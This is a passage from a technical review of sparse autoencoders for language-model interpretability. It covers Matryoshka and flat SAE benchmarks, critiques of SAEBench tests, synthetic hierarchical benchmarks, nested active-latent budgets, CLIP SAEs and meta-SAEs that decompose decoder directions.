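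The Matryoshka SAEs clearly beat all six flat designs on the two switching-off tests. On sparse probing, they did best at the lower L0s and beat BatchTopK at every L0.

The advantage also grew with dictionary size. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and averaged their scores over L0s of 40, 80 and 160. With more latents, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while the flat designs often got worse.

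Karvonen and colleagues report a wider comparison of more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, a smaller open model. At L0s of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, the two switching-off tests and RAVEL. RAVEL tests whether researchers can edit one fact about something without changing others. For example, they copy selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

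Matryoshka SAEs did not score best on loss recovered, unlearning (removing a body of knowledge while leaving the rest intact) or automated interpretability. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent from examples, then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka and BatchTopK latents scored about equally well on this test. *AbsTopK* (2025), which evaluates a different SAE design, omits the test because other researchers have questioned its reliability.

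These two sets of results are not independent, because Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both papers and Bussmann and colleagues took their flat SAEs from the SAEBench collection. The results also show only how SAEs rank against each other. Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler methods without SAEs do better on several of the tasks.

### Problems with the tests

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin checked six SAEBench tests and concluded that researchers should stop using both switching-off tests.

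He first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 20 latents switched off, targeted probe perturbation gave an average score of 0.045 and a standard deviation of 0.016. By his formula, two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.063, more than the average score itself, for anyone to be confident that one was better. For spurious correlation removal, the average was 0.263 and the required difference was about 0.03. The Matryoshka SAEs lead at several sparsity levels, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't show that the tests measure the right thing.

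Chanin's other checks suggest that both tests may do so. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and tested them during training. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell over time for all four, as if training made the SAEs worse.

With 10 latents switched off, spurious correlation removal scores fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs but not for the two Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin treats any decline as a fault in the test. But flat SAEs may instead become worse at isolating concepts as they learn to absorb, in which case the test would be detecting the problem that the nested loss is meant to fix.

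Chanin's results on artificial data are harder to explain away. He built a perfect dictionary from the true features and found that 11 of 35 trained SAEs beat it on spurious correlation removal. Among the trained SAEs, this score rose with true quality when he switched off 10 latents (a rank correlation of 0.65) but fell with it when he switched off 500 (−0.64). Karvonen and colleagues focus on 20 latents, where the correlation was still positive. But even at 10 latents, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the artificial features occurred or how much their strength varied. Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with true quality at 10 latents. The Matryoshka SAEs' large lead on these two tests is therefore weak evidence of higher quality.

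Sparse probing held up better. Its scores rose with true quality on the artificial data, and a version with 113 datasets was the most reliable test Chanin examined. But it uses only the encoder. When he shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE, its sparse probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, while one of its RAVEL scores fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A random dictionary with the same L0 still scored 0.744 on sparse probing. So the Matryoshka SAEs' sparse probing results are evidence that their latents fire at the right times, but not that their decoder directions are clean. RAVEL also tests the decoder, and its main score was very stable across repeated runs, but Chanin could not compare that score with true quality because RAVEL needs a real language model.

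He also compared Matryoshka SAEs with one, two, three or four random prefixes per training step, training each version three times. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and on several of the others, the best version changed with the random seed. This is a reason for caution about small differences between prefix designs, such as the slightly lower scores for random prefixes in Bussmann and colleagues' experiments.

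Chanin did not audit the absorption score, because it is meant to diagnose one failure, not to measure overall quality, so its noise is less well known. A drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is large, but part of it could come from how the test defines absorption.

### Artificial data with a known hierarchy

Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to avoid relying on indirect measures. It generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root feature and three levels below it, and each feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can occur only with its parent, and two children of the same parent cannot occur together. Each activation contains 34 features on average.

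Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because they assumed that SAEs for language models are also too narrow to hold every feature. The Matryoshka SAEs had prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The researchers matched each latent to the true feature with the closest direction and measured how well the latent detected it. They repeated this at L0s from 15 to 45, with five runs at each.

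Matryoshka SAEs gave the best detectors, and their directions were closest to the true ones. Their peak F1 score was about 0.88, well below the 0.974 reached by probes trained with the correct labels. They also explained relatively little variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before picking the next, reconstructed best but recovered the features poorly. The slightly worse reconstruction on Gemma-2-2B is therefore compatible with a better dictionary.

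Matryoshka SAEs still performed best overall when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper or changed how often features occurred and how strongly they were correlated. But in one test where feature strengths varied widely, SAEs with a simple L1 penalty found the most accurate directions.

The benchmark suits nested training in several ways. Features become less frequent at each level down the trees, so the 128 roots are also the 128 most common features. Average strengths range only from 5 down to 4, so no child is several times as strong as its parent, the situation in which the nested loss can favour absorption. The first prefix also has 128 latents, one for each root, which nobody can arrange for a language model.

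The Matryoshka SAEs in this test also used a modified term for reviving inactive latents. The usual term trains these latents to reduce the error of the full dictionary. The modified term trains the inactive latents in each group to reduce the error of their own prefix, which is much larger for the early groups. Results were worse without this change, especially at low L0. Even with the change, many latents were almost never active at an L0 of 15.

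*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a different ranking on the same benchmark. The researchers reused the settings from their own experiments and measured the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent:

| Design | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

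Part of the disagreement may arise because *Sanity Checks* used 100 active latents, about three times the true number of features per activation. But the Matryoshka SAE also came last with 20 active latents, which is within the range Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, although it was only just behind BatchTopK. The loss term for reviving inactive latents may also contribute, as may other training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results are better evidence of what a carefully tuned Matryoshka SAE can achieve, but the *Sanity Checks* results show that the benefit may not appear with other settings.

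### Chess and Othello

Bussmann and colleagues also tested Matryoshka SAEs on models trained only on chess or Othello games, where researchers can compare the latents with the actual board. They measured how well the board can be reconstructed from the latents, and also feature coverage, which is how well individual latents match a list of board features chosen in advance.

In one comparison, there was no significant difference between Matryoshka SAEs and four flat designs (ReLU, P-annealing, Gated and TopK). Scores were similar at L0s up to about 150, where each design also tended to do best. At higher L0s, the Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on the chess model.

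Bussmann and colleagues think the chess model's small size may partly explain this. Its activations have 512 dimensions, and 150 active latents equal 29% of that number. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so even their highest L0, 320, equals only 14%. The chess model's higher ratio could explain the weaker scores at high L0, but not the lack of any advantage at lower L0s.

The kind of feature may also matter. "White knight on f3" combines a colour, a piece and a square, none of which is the parent of the other two. If the model represents the board mostly through such combinations, it may have few of the general features with many children that nested training protects. The result is a reason not to assume that nested training improves every dictionary, though it does not contradict the findings on language models.

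### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its collection for the Gemma 3 models, in December 2025. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions "a version of Matryoshka loss" and says earlier work had found that it reduces absorption.

The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs also differ from those of Bussmann and colleagues in using JumpReLU instead of BatchTopK and in adding two penalties, one that pushes L0 towards a chosen target and one on latents that fire too often. The technical paper by McDougall and colleagues doesn't give the prefix sizes. Chanin used random prefixes in his experiments because, to his knowledge, Gemma Scope 2 does the same.

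McDougall and colleagues did not compare the SAEs with flat versions. To see the effect of nested training, they measured only how often latents fire depending on their position in the dictionary. In SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter model, earlier latents fired much more often than later ones, though frequency did not fall strictly with position. The paper lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open question, but Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma Scope*, says the training helps SAEs "detect more useful concepts". The page gives no measurements.

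The penalty on frequent latents could also work against the nested loss. McDougall and colleagues found that a strong version of the penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that frequent latents were slightly less interpretable on an automated test, which is a reason to remove them. But if a general concept occurs on 15% of tokens, no single latent can cover it, so the SAE has to split the concept across several latents or miss some of its occurrences. Most general concepts are probably rarer than this, but nobody has measured how many the penalty affects.

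### From first letters to other general concepts

The clearest result in favour of Matryoshka SAEs is still on first letters, which are unusually well suited to the method. Most words that start with S each make up a tiny share of the total, so their latents tend to come after the general latent for S.

Other general concepts have a few very common children. Commas, for example, make up a large share of punctuation marks. Suppose that the first prefix holds one latent and that a child's own direction is s times as strong as its parent's. By the same calculation as in the earlier strong-child example, a latent that combines the child with its parent reduces the error more than the parent latent does once the child accounts for more than 1 ÷ (1 + s²) of the parent's cases. This threshold is one half when the two are equally strong and about 31% when the child is 1.5 times as strong. At that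 second strength, a comma latent that had absorbed "punctuation" could come first if 40% of punctuation marks were commas.

A real first prefix has 2,048 latents, so it would probably have room for both "punctuation" and "comma". But the two would then share a group, and the nested loss gives no protection within a group. The first-letter test mostly covers the opposite case, in which a common parent has rare children in later groups. Its results probably apply best to concepts with a similar structure, such as surnames or place names.

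First letters are also simpler than many concepts people care about. A word's spelling settles whether it starts with S, while sarcasm and deception depend on context and may be matters of degree. The sparse probing and RAVEL results suggest that the benefit extends to some concepts based on meaning, such as professions and facts about cities, but neither test measures absorption directly. A latent for "nurse" can classify most texts correctly and still fail on one particular kind of nurse. A more direct check would repeat the absorption test on concepts with known members, such as punctuation marks, countries and female names, and compare common members with rare ones.

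## How does limiting active features differ from limiting the dictionary?

A "small set of features" can mean that few latents are available in total, or that few are active on each input. A Matryoshka prefix limits the available latents, so every input is reconstructed from the same first few thousand. A smaller TopK budget reduces how many latents are active on each input, but they can still come from anywhere in the dictionary.

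The same choice comes up in search engines, which store a vector for every item. The classifier by Kusupati and colleagues can shorten every vector to its first few numbers. *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) instead expands each vector into a larger space and keeps only its k strongest entries, which differ from item to item. Researchers have used the name Matryoshka for SAEs of both kinds, so readers can easily mistake results about one kind for evidence about the other.

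### Two ways to cut 1,000 latents

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in flat TopK SAEs a latent's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ its frequency rank, with a steeper drop among the rarest latents. A dictionary of 1,000 latents with 10 active on each input would roughly fit this pattern if the most frequent latent fired on every input and each later one fired on a share of 1.39 ÷ rank. The 100 most frequent latents would then account for an average of 6.8 of the 10 active latents. Cutting the dictionary to those 100 would therefore remove 90% of the latents but only about a third of the activity, while limiting each input to 3 active latents would remove 70% of the activity and keep the whole dictionary.

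The damage to an input depends on which latents it uses and how strongly. Suppose ten latents with perpendicular directions of length one reconstruct an input exactly, with strengths 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Dropping a latent adds the square of its strength to the error, so dropping all ten would give an error of 50. For a common input, such as "the" in an everyday sentence, all ten latents are among the first 100. For a rare input, such as the name of an obscure mineral, the latent with strength 4 and one of those with strength 3 are outside the first 100.

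| Input | Error with the dictionary cut to 100 | Error with the budget cut to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 16 |
| Rare | 25 | 16 |

The smaller dictionary reconstructs the common input perfectly but loses half of the rare one, including the part that identifies the mineral. The smaller budget keeps the two mineral latents and loses weaker ones, perhaps for grammar or punctuation. If the two rare latents had strength 1, the budget cut would lose both, while the dictionary cut would add an error of only 2. A dictionary cut therefore removes latents based only on how rare they are, and a budget cut based only on how weak they are.

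Experiments can limit the dictionary and the number of active latents at the same time. When Peter and Søgaard shortened a dictionary, they reduced the number of active latents in proportion, so cutting the dictionary from 1,000 latents to 100 would also cut the active latents from 10 to 1. The error on the common input would then be 34 instead of 0, entirely because fewer latents could be active.

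The number of active latents can also vary between inputs. BatchTopK fixes only the total across a batch, and *SoftSAE* (2026) trains a predictor of how many latents to use for each input, with a penalty that keeps the average at a chosen level. With an average of 3, an SAE could use 1 latent for "the" and 5 for the mineral.

In trained SAEs, limiting the number of active latents has a different effect from limiting the dictionary's width. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests every combination of three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents) and three active-latent budgets (32, 64 and 128), with three training runs each. It uses paraphrased text to measure how reliably latents for rare features respond. Although a larger budget gives rare features more room, this score fell by 14.8 percentage points as the budget grew from 32 to 128. It differed by only about 1.9 points between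 widths. Larger budgets improved reconstruction, but they also left more activations close to the TopK cut-off, where a small change in wording can decide whether a latent fires.

A wider dictionary also cannot simply replace a larger budget of active latents. Under the scaling law given earlier, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), doubling the dictionary reduces the part of the error that depends on width by about 11% with 32 active latents and 14% with 128.

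### One SAE for several budgets

Changing the budget of a finished TopK SAE works poorly if training used only one value. Gao and colleagues kept different numbers of the strongest latents after training. Error continued to fall slightly beyond the training budget, then rose substantially as they added more latents, although the effect on the language model's predictions was milder. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to the training budget. This is probably because a latent outside the top k doesn't affect the reconstruction of that input, so training never corrects its activation there. Raising the budget adds these uncorrected values to the reconstruction.

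Multi-TopK adds up the reconstruction errors at more than one budget of active latents. One version adds the error with k active latents to one-eighth of the error with 4k. For k = 32, it measures the error using the strongest 32 latents and again using the strongest 128. This was enough to make reconstruction improve steadily as the budget increased, though the error at k was slightly higher.

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) extends this with HierarchicalTopK, which averages the reconstruction error over every budget from 1 to 128 active latents. For each input, the SAE selects the 128 strongest latents, adds them to the reconstruction from strongest to weakest and computes the error after each addition. A running sum keeps the extra compute small, and a training step took about as long as for an ordinary TopK SAE.

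The HierarchicalTopK SAE was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and a billion tokens, then compared with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at budgets of 32, 64 and 128 active latents. It explained at least as much variance as the separate SAEs at every budget up to 128. Scoring only every eighth budget during training worked equally well, but scoring only 1, 64 and 128 gave clearly worse results below 128. HierarchicalTopK was not trained on budgets above 128. In that range, BatchTopK SAEs continued to improve up to about 512, probably because their budget already varies between inputs.

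Balagansky and colleagues also found that cutting the budget can shrink the usable dictionary. When they reduced the budget of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained with a budget of 128, the number of latents that fired less than once per 100,000 tokens grew quickly, because latents that are never among the strongest stop firing. HierarchicalTopK kept considerably more latents in use. Its latents also scored almost as well on an automated interpretability test at a budget of 128 as at 32, while TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 128 scored lower than those trained at 32.

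Balagansky and colleagues tested one language model, Gemma, and measured reconstruction by variance explained, not loss recovered. Their results show that one SAE can replace several at different sparsity levels, but not how well Gemma would predict text from the sparsest reconstructions.

### The hierarchical SAE for CLIP

CLIP is a model that turns images and captions into vectors, and matching images and captions get similar vectors. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained what they call a Matryoshka SAE on these vectors. Like Multi-TopK, it nests sets of active latents rather than prefixes of the dictionary. The 64 strongest latents on an image must reconstruct its vector, as must the 128 strongest, and so on up to the full dictionary. These sets are chosen separately for each image, so a latent can be among the top 64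 for one photograph and inactive for another.

They tried two ways of weighting the levels. Uniform weighting counts every level's error equally. Reverse weighting gives smaller budgets more weight. With seven levels, the weights run from 7 for the smallest budget to 1 for the largest, so the smallest budget has a quarter of the total weight instead of a seventh.

In the main comparison, the TopK limit is removed after training, so every latent with a positive activation contributes. The table shows results on ImageNet photographs for dictionaries of 6,144 latents. The paper gives sparsity as the share of inactive latents, converted here to approximate counts. The last column shows how often a classifier gives the same answer from the reconstruction as from the original vector.

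| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, L1 weight 0.003 | 2,160 | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| TopK, trained with 64 | 310 | 82.8% | 93.0% |
| TopK, trained with 256 | 610 | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Nested, reverse weights | 1,050 | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Nested, uniform weights | 1,550 | 99.8% | 99.5% |

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that their SAE balances sparsity and reconstruction better than the alternatives. The comparison with ReLU supports this, since the uniform version explained slightly more variance with about 600 fewer active latents. The comparison with TopK is less clear, because the reverse-weighted SAE explained 0.4 percentage points more variance than the TopK SAE trained with 256 active latents but used about 70% more of them. The classifier agreed equally often with both.

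Near-perfect reconstruction is also less impressive here than it would be for a sparser SAE, because both nested SAEs activated more latents than the 768 entries in a CLIP vector. Without the limit, the TopK SAEs activated far more latents than their training budgets allowed, about 310 instead of 64 in one case. In a separate test, their reconstructions stopped improving soon after the number of active latents passed the training budget, so most of the extra latents probably made the SAEs less sparse without improving reconstruction much.

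Measuring sparsity as a share of the dictionary can also hide a rise in the number of active latents as the dictionary grows. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that their SAE became sparser with more latents. In the reverse-weighted version, the share of inactive latents rose from 82.9% to 92.7% as the dictionary grew from 6,144 to 24,576 latents, but the number of active latents per image also rose, from about 1,050 to 1,790.

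A fairer test compared all the SAEs at equal counts by keeping only a chosen number of the strongest latents for each image. With very few latents, the nested SAEs did slightly worse than a TopK SAE trained with 32 active latents, but they overtook it at slightly higher counts. They also did better than ReLU SAEs when few latents were active. This is good evidence that nested budgets make an SAE more flexible.

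The nested SAEs also transferred better from images to captions than TopK SAEs did. Without further training, the reverse-weighted version explained 94% of the variance in caption vectors, against 63% for the TopK SAE trained with 256 active features. But the ReLU SAE in the table explained 96%, so nesting is not necessary for good transfer.

Nested budgets didn't produce more latents with simple names than a small fixed budget did. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared decoder directions with CLIP's vectors for common caption words. They counted a latent if it matched one word closely and at least twice as well as the next word. The TopK SAE trained with 64 active latents had 238 that qualified, compared with 140 and 125 for the two nested versions and 29 for the ReLU SAE. The test misses some good latents because the word list contains near-duplicates such as "blue" and "blau", but it gives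 no evidence that nested budgets produce clearer concepts.

### Strong latents and general latents

Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that small budgets of active latents capture coarse concepts and larger ones add detail. To test this, they order latents by strength and measure reconstruction. The results show that the strongest latents carry the most information about an image, but those latents need not be general. For example, on a photograph of a police car, "police" may well be stronger than "vehicle".

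Very low limits on active latents can even favour absorption. For the earlier pair, "starts with S" (p) and "short" (c), suppose the loss adds the errors with one and two active latents. On the activation p + c, a faithful dictionary has an error of 1 with one latent and 0 with two. An absorbing dictionary has a single latent for p + c, so its error is 0 in both cases. The summed loss therefore favours absorption by 1, whereas a prefix boundary between parent and child penalises it by 1.

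HierarchicalTopK includes a budget of 1, so this incentive applies to it directly. Balagansky and colleagues found that its latents tended to fire less often and more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs. They think the loss encourages latents that can reconstruct an input well on their own, which would favour specific latents over general ones. The incentive should be weaker in the CLIP SAE, whose smallest budget of 64 may be large enough for both parent and child latents to be active. Neither team measured absorption, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

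Nested budgets can support the claim that a few latents summarise each input, but they cannot show that a small general vocabulary is enough, because different inputs may use different latents and together use the whole dictionary. Showing this requires a fixed list of latents, such as a prefix of the dictionary, so that researchers can inspect every latent on the list and test what the model can do with those alone. Peter and Søgaard found that the innermost latents of their Matryoshka SAE were also easier to interpret than the outermost. When a language model predicted the latents' activity, its predictions had an average correlation with the true values of 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost. However, a latent's place in a short prefix reflects how useful it is, and a useful latent is not necessarily a general one.

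An SAE can also limit both. *CFM* (2026) describes one for CLIP's representations of image patches, with 8,192 latents in six nested groups and an average of 12 active per patch. Its first group has about 66 latents, few enough for a person to check each one.

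## What does an autoencoder trained on decoder directions reveal?

Nested training builds general latents into a dictionary from the start. Researchers can also look for general features in a finished flat dictionary, because splitting and absorption leave the general component inside the decoder directions of the specific latents. A second SAE, called a meta-SAE, may be able to extract these shared components when trained on the decoder directions of the first. Its dictionary entries are called meta-latents. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a 2024 online post by Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, introduced the method, and Leask and colleagues developed it further in a 2025 paper.

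### Breaking "Einstein" into parts

An ordinary SAE trains on activations, with one vector per token. A meta-SAE trains on decoder directions, with one vector per latent and no text at all. Leask and colleagues began with a flat SAE of 49,152 latents for GPT-2 Small. Its decoder directions have 768 entries, the same as the activations, so the second SAE can have the same form as the first. For a decoder direction d, it computes

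d̂ = g₁(d) u₁ + g₂(d) u₂ + … + gₘ(d) uₘ + b

Here each u is the direction of a meta-latent, each g is how strongly that meta-latent fires on d, and m is 2,304. Training lowers the squared error ‖d − d̂‖². A BatchTopK rule keeps an average of four meta-latents active per decoder direction. The original SAE trained on activations from 300 million tokens. The meta-SAE has only 49,152 training examples, so training passes over them 2,000 times.

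With these numbers, the average meta-latent is active on about 85 latents (49,152 × 4 ÷ 2,304). The meta-SAE has too few meta-latents to store a copy of every decoder direction, so it does best with components that many directions share. To find out what a meta-latent stands for, researchers look at the latents on which it is active and ask what they have in common. They can then list the parts of any latent:

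| Latent | Parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists and their work; fame; outer space; Germany; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Sport; leagues; Ireland; physical actions and activities; an initial R |
| Android (the phone software) | Operating systems; Californian cities; mobile phones |

The most frequent meta-latent in the 2024 post is active on 2% of latents and has no clear meaning. Bussmann and colleagues suggest it may be an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents don't capture.

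The method also shows what happens when a latent splits. The researchers trained one meta-SAE on the decoder directions of eight dictionaries at once, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. In the dictionary of 24,576 latents, one latent fires on the word "talk", and its only part is for talking or speaking. In the dictionary of 49,152, seven latents replace it. The post lists the parts of six of these, and all six include the "talking" part. Five add something else, such as a part for "let's" or for verbs that begin a sentence. The general feature is still present, but only inside the directions of more specific latents. This example may be unusually clear, because latents from small dictionaries have near-copies in larger ones, which makes it easier for the meta-SAE to give a general feature its own meta-latent.

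### How well the parts fit

The meta-SAE in the 2025 paper explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. If the decoder directions and meta-latents were all random, the best four meta-latents for each decoder direction would explain only about 5%. Training the meta-latents would raise this somewhat, but probably to far less than 55%, so the decoder directions have a lot in common.

The fit varies between latents. In the 2024 post, the six parts of "Einstein" fire at strengths between 0.19 and 0.31. If the parts were at right angles to each other, they would account for about 37% of the squared length of the "Einstein" direction.

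Leask and colleagues also tested whether a latent can be identified from descriptions of its meta-latents. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each latent from text that activated it, then described each meta-latent from the latents on which it was active. For each of 1,000 random latents, the model read the descriptions of the latent's meta-latents and picked the latent's own description from a list of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

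This shows that the parts are relevant, but the test was fairly easy. The four wrong answers described random latents, so the model could often succeed by recognising the topic. For example, "science" and "famous people" are enough to tell a latent for Einstein from one for commas, but not from one for Edison. The description of a meta-latent could also draw on the latent that the model later had to identify, although that latent would be only one of dozens behind the description.

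Many of the 2,304 meta-latents closely resemble latents in a small ordinary SAE, which has 3,072 latents and was trained on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from ordinary SAEs and retrained only the encoder, the reconstruction of the decoder directions got only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in large dictionaries are partly compositions of latents in smaller ones.

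The meta-SAE and the 3,072-latent SAE relate the large SAE's latents to each other in different ways. Bussmann and colleagues linked two of the large SAE's latents if they shared a meta-latent, then separately linked those that were close to the same latent in the small SAE. Only about 29% of the links agreed. For a single latent such as "Einstein", though, the closest latents in the small SAE cover much the same topics as the meta-latents, including science, prominent figures, Germany and astronomy. Someone who already has a small SAE may therefore not need a meta-SAE, although a meta-SAE takes less compute to train than another SAE on activations.

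### Are latents atomic?

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (made of units with no smaller parts). They tested completeness by moving latents between dictionaries, which they call SAE stitching, and atomicity with the meta-SAE. They argue that the "Einstein" latent isn't atomic because it breaks into science, fame and Germany.

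The sparsity constraint is a reason to expect this. A text about Einstein usually involves someone who is famous, German and a scientist, so one latent that combines these components keeps fewer latents active than a separate latent for each. Chanin and colleagues proved that the same incentive exists for a parent and child feature.

The meta-latents leave nearly half of the variance unexplained, though. Apart from the initial E, the parts of "Einstein" would fit Max Planck about as well, so most of what distinguishes the two must be in the remainder. Bussmann and colleagues accept that the meta-latents don't fully account for Einstein, and say the remainder may be unique to him or may break down further. Either way, the Einstein direction isn't atomic, because it shares several components with other directions, but "German", "scientist" and "famous" don't fully describe it.

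Whether a latent looks atomic also depends on the size of the meta-SAE. With 49,152 meta-latents, each could copy one decoder direction, so every latent would have a single part, but with only 2,304, most latents have to share meta-latents. The researchers recognise this and don't claim that meta-latents are the model's true basic units, and they would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width.

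A commenter on the post questioned whether a good decomposition shows anything wrong with the original SAE, since a smaller dictionary might roughly summarize even an ideal one if it could drop rare properties with little loss. One of the researchers replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, but added that such a dictionary may be neither possible nor desirable.

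This disagreement depends on how the model represents related concepts. If GPT-2 represents Einstein and Planck with overlapping directions, an accurate dictionary must contain that overlap, and a meta-SAE will find it. The overlap would then come from GPT-2 rather than from the sparsity constraint. The "Californian cities" part of "Android" could be an example, since it probably reflects an association with Silicon Valley rather than a component of the concept of an operating system.

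Another commenter pointed out that training a meta-SAE gives the same weight to a latent that fires on one token in ten as to one that fires on one in a million. Compared with an SAE trained on activations, a meta-SAE should therefore describe common concepts less precisely and rare ones more precisely. Equal weighting also means that the 55% is a share of the variance in the dictionary, not of what the model represents on typical text. The commenter suggested sampling decoder directions for training in proportion to their latents' average activation. One of the researchers found the argument plausible and added that meta-SAEs probably also favour features that split into many latents, since a component shared by many latents helps reconstruct all of them.

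### Does the model use the parts?

Describing a direction with a few components does not show that the model computes with them. A component's size is also a poor guide to its effect on the model. In the Gemma-2-2B example from Chanin and colleagues, the "short" latent affected the model's answer through a "starts with S" component that made up only about 1.4% of the squared length of the latent's direction. A meta-SAE that uses four components per direction could drop such a component and lose almost no explained variance.

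Bussmann and colleagues tested for a causal effect by editing what GPT-2 Small predicts about cities. The 49,152-latent SAE has separate latents for Tokyo and Paris. When they switched off the Tokyo latent and switched on the Paris one, the model predicted Paris's country, language, continent and currency for Tokyo. They then removed three of the Tokyo latent's parts (city references, names starting with T, and Japan) and added one of the Paris latent's parts, for features of Romance languages. After this edit, the model favoured French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

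This is some evidence that later layers respond to the parts separately, but the separation was incomplete. Before the edit, the model gave "Japan" about 330 times the probability of "France" as Tokyo's country, and afterwards less than 3 times. Another edit made the model place Tokyo in France by adding a part for the letters "us", which the researchers could not explain satisfactorily. They found the successful edits by trying every combination of the two cities' parts, so some may have worked by luck. They also did not check how the edits affected the model's other predictions.

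A broader test would be to rebuild every decoder direction from its meta-latents, leave the encoder unchanged and measure how well GPT-2 predicts text from the resulting reconstructions. Nobody appears to have published this measurement. Leask and colleagues report next-token loss for the original SAEs, but for the meta-SAE they report only how well it reconstructs decoder directions.

The 55% figure for decoder directions does not show how well the rebuilt activations would preserve the model's predictions. If several latents active on the same token share a part, their contributions to that part add up, while the missing remainders point in different directions and add up more slowly. The rebuilt activation could then be considerably more accurate than the average rebuilt decoder direction. But the remainders may contain details that matter for predicting the next word, such as whether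 a sentence is about Einstein or Planck. Comparing the results with an ordinary SAE of about 2,304 latents would show whether decomposing a large dictionary preserves more of the model's predictions than training a small one.

### A measure of shared structure

Even if meta-latents aren't the model's basic units, the variance they explain measures how much latents overlap. Suppose a parent has direction p and each of its children has its own direction c, all orthogonal unit vectors. If the child latents absorb the parent, their decoder directions become p + c, scaled to length one. A single meta-latent for p can account for half of the squared length of each of these directions. In a faithful dictionary, each child's decoder direction is just c, and the same meta-latent accounts for none of it. A dictionary with less absorption or composition should therefore be harder for a meta-SAE to reconstruct.

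In the Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues used meta-SAEs to compare nested and flat dictionaries. They took the five prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE, with 2,304 to 36,864 latents, and trained a BatchTopK SAE to match each in size and sparsity. They then trained a meta-SAE on each dictionary's decoder directions, with a quarter as many latents as the dictionary and an average of four active per direction. At the largest size, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. The share rose with size for the BatchTopK dictionaries but stayed roughly constant for the Matryoshka ones. This fits the theory that flat dictionaries, as they get wider, repeat general components inside more and more specific latents.

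The 55% here matches the GPT-2 figure only by coincidence. The GPT-2 meta-SAE was about 5% as large as its dictionary, not 25%, and a larger meta-SAE can explain more.

A low score isn't always good. Random directions share very little, so a dictionary of useless latents would score lower than any good dictionary. Because the meta-SAE counts every latent equally, many rarely active latents with poorly trained directions could also lower the score. The Matryoshka SAEs' much lower absorption rate makes the favourable explanation more likely, but noisier latents could account for some of the 13-point gap.

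### Training an SAE against its meta-SAE

If a meta-SAE can detect shared components, it can also help remove them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalised the SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct its decoder directions. The penalty for latent i is

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² ÷ σ²)

and the SAE's training loss becomes

usual loss + λ₂ × (average of pᵢ over all latents)

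Here d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of decoder direction dᵢ, λ₂ weights the penalty, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. With σ² = 1, the penalty is 1 for a perfectly reconstructed direction, 0.64 for one with a squared error of 0.45, and 0.37 for one with a squared error of 1.

Training alternates between 10 steps on the SAE and 5 steps on the meta-SAE. While the SAE trains on activations, the meta-SAE stays fixed, and the penalty moves each decoder direction away from the meta-SAE's current reconstruction of it. This weakens the components that the direction shares with others. The SAE then stays fixed while the meta-SAE trains on the new decoder directions. If the SAE has only moved its shared components elsewhere, the meta-SAE can find them again, and the next SAE phase penalises them.

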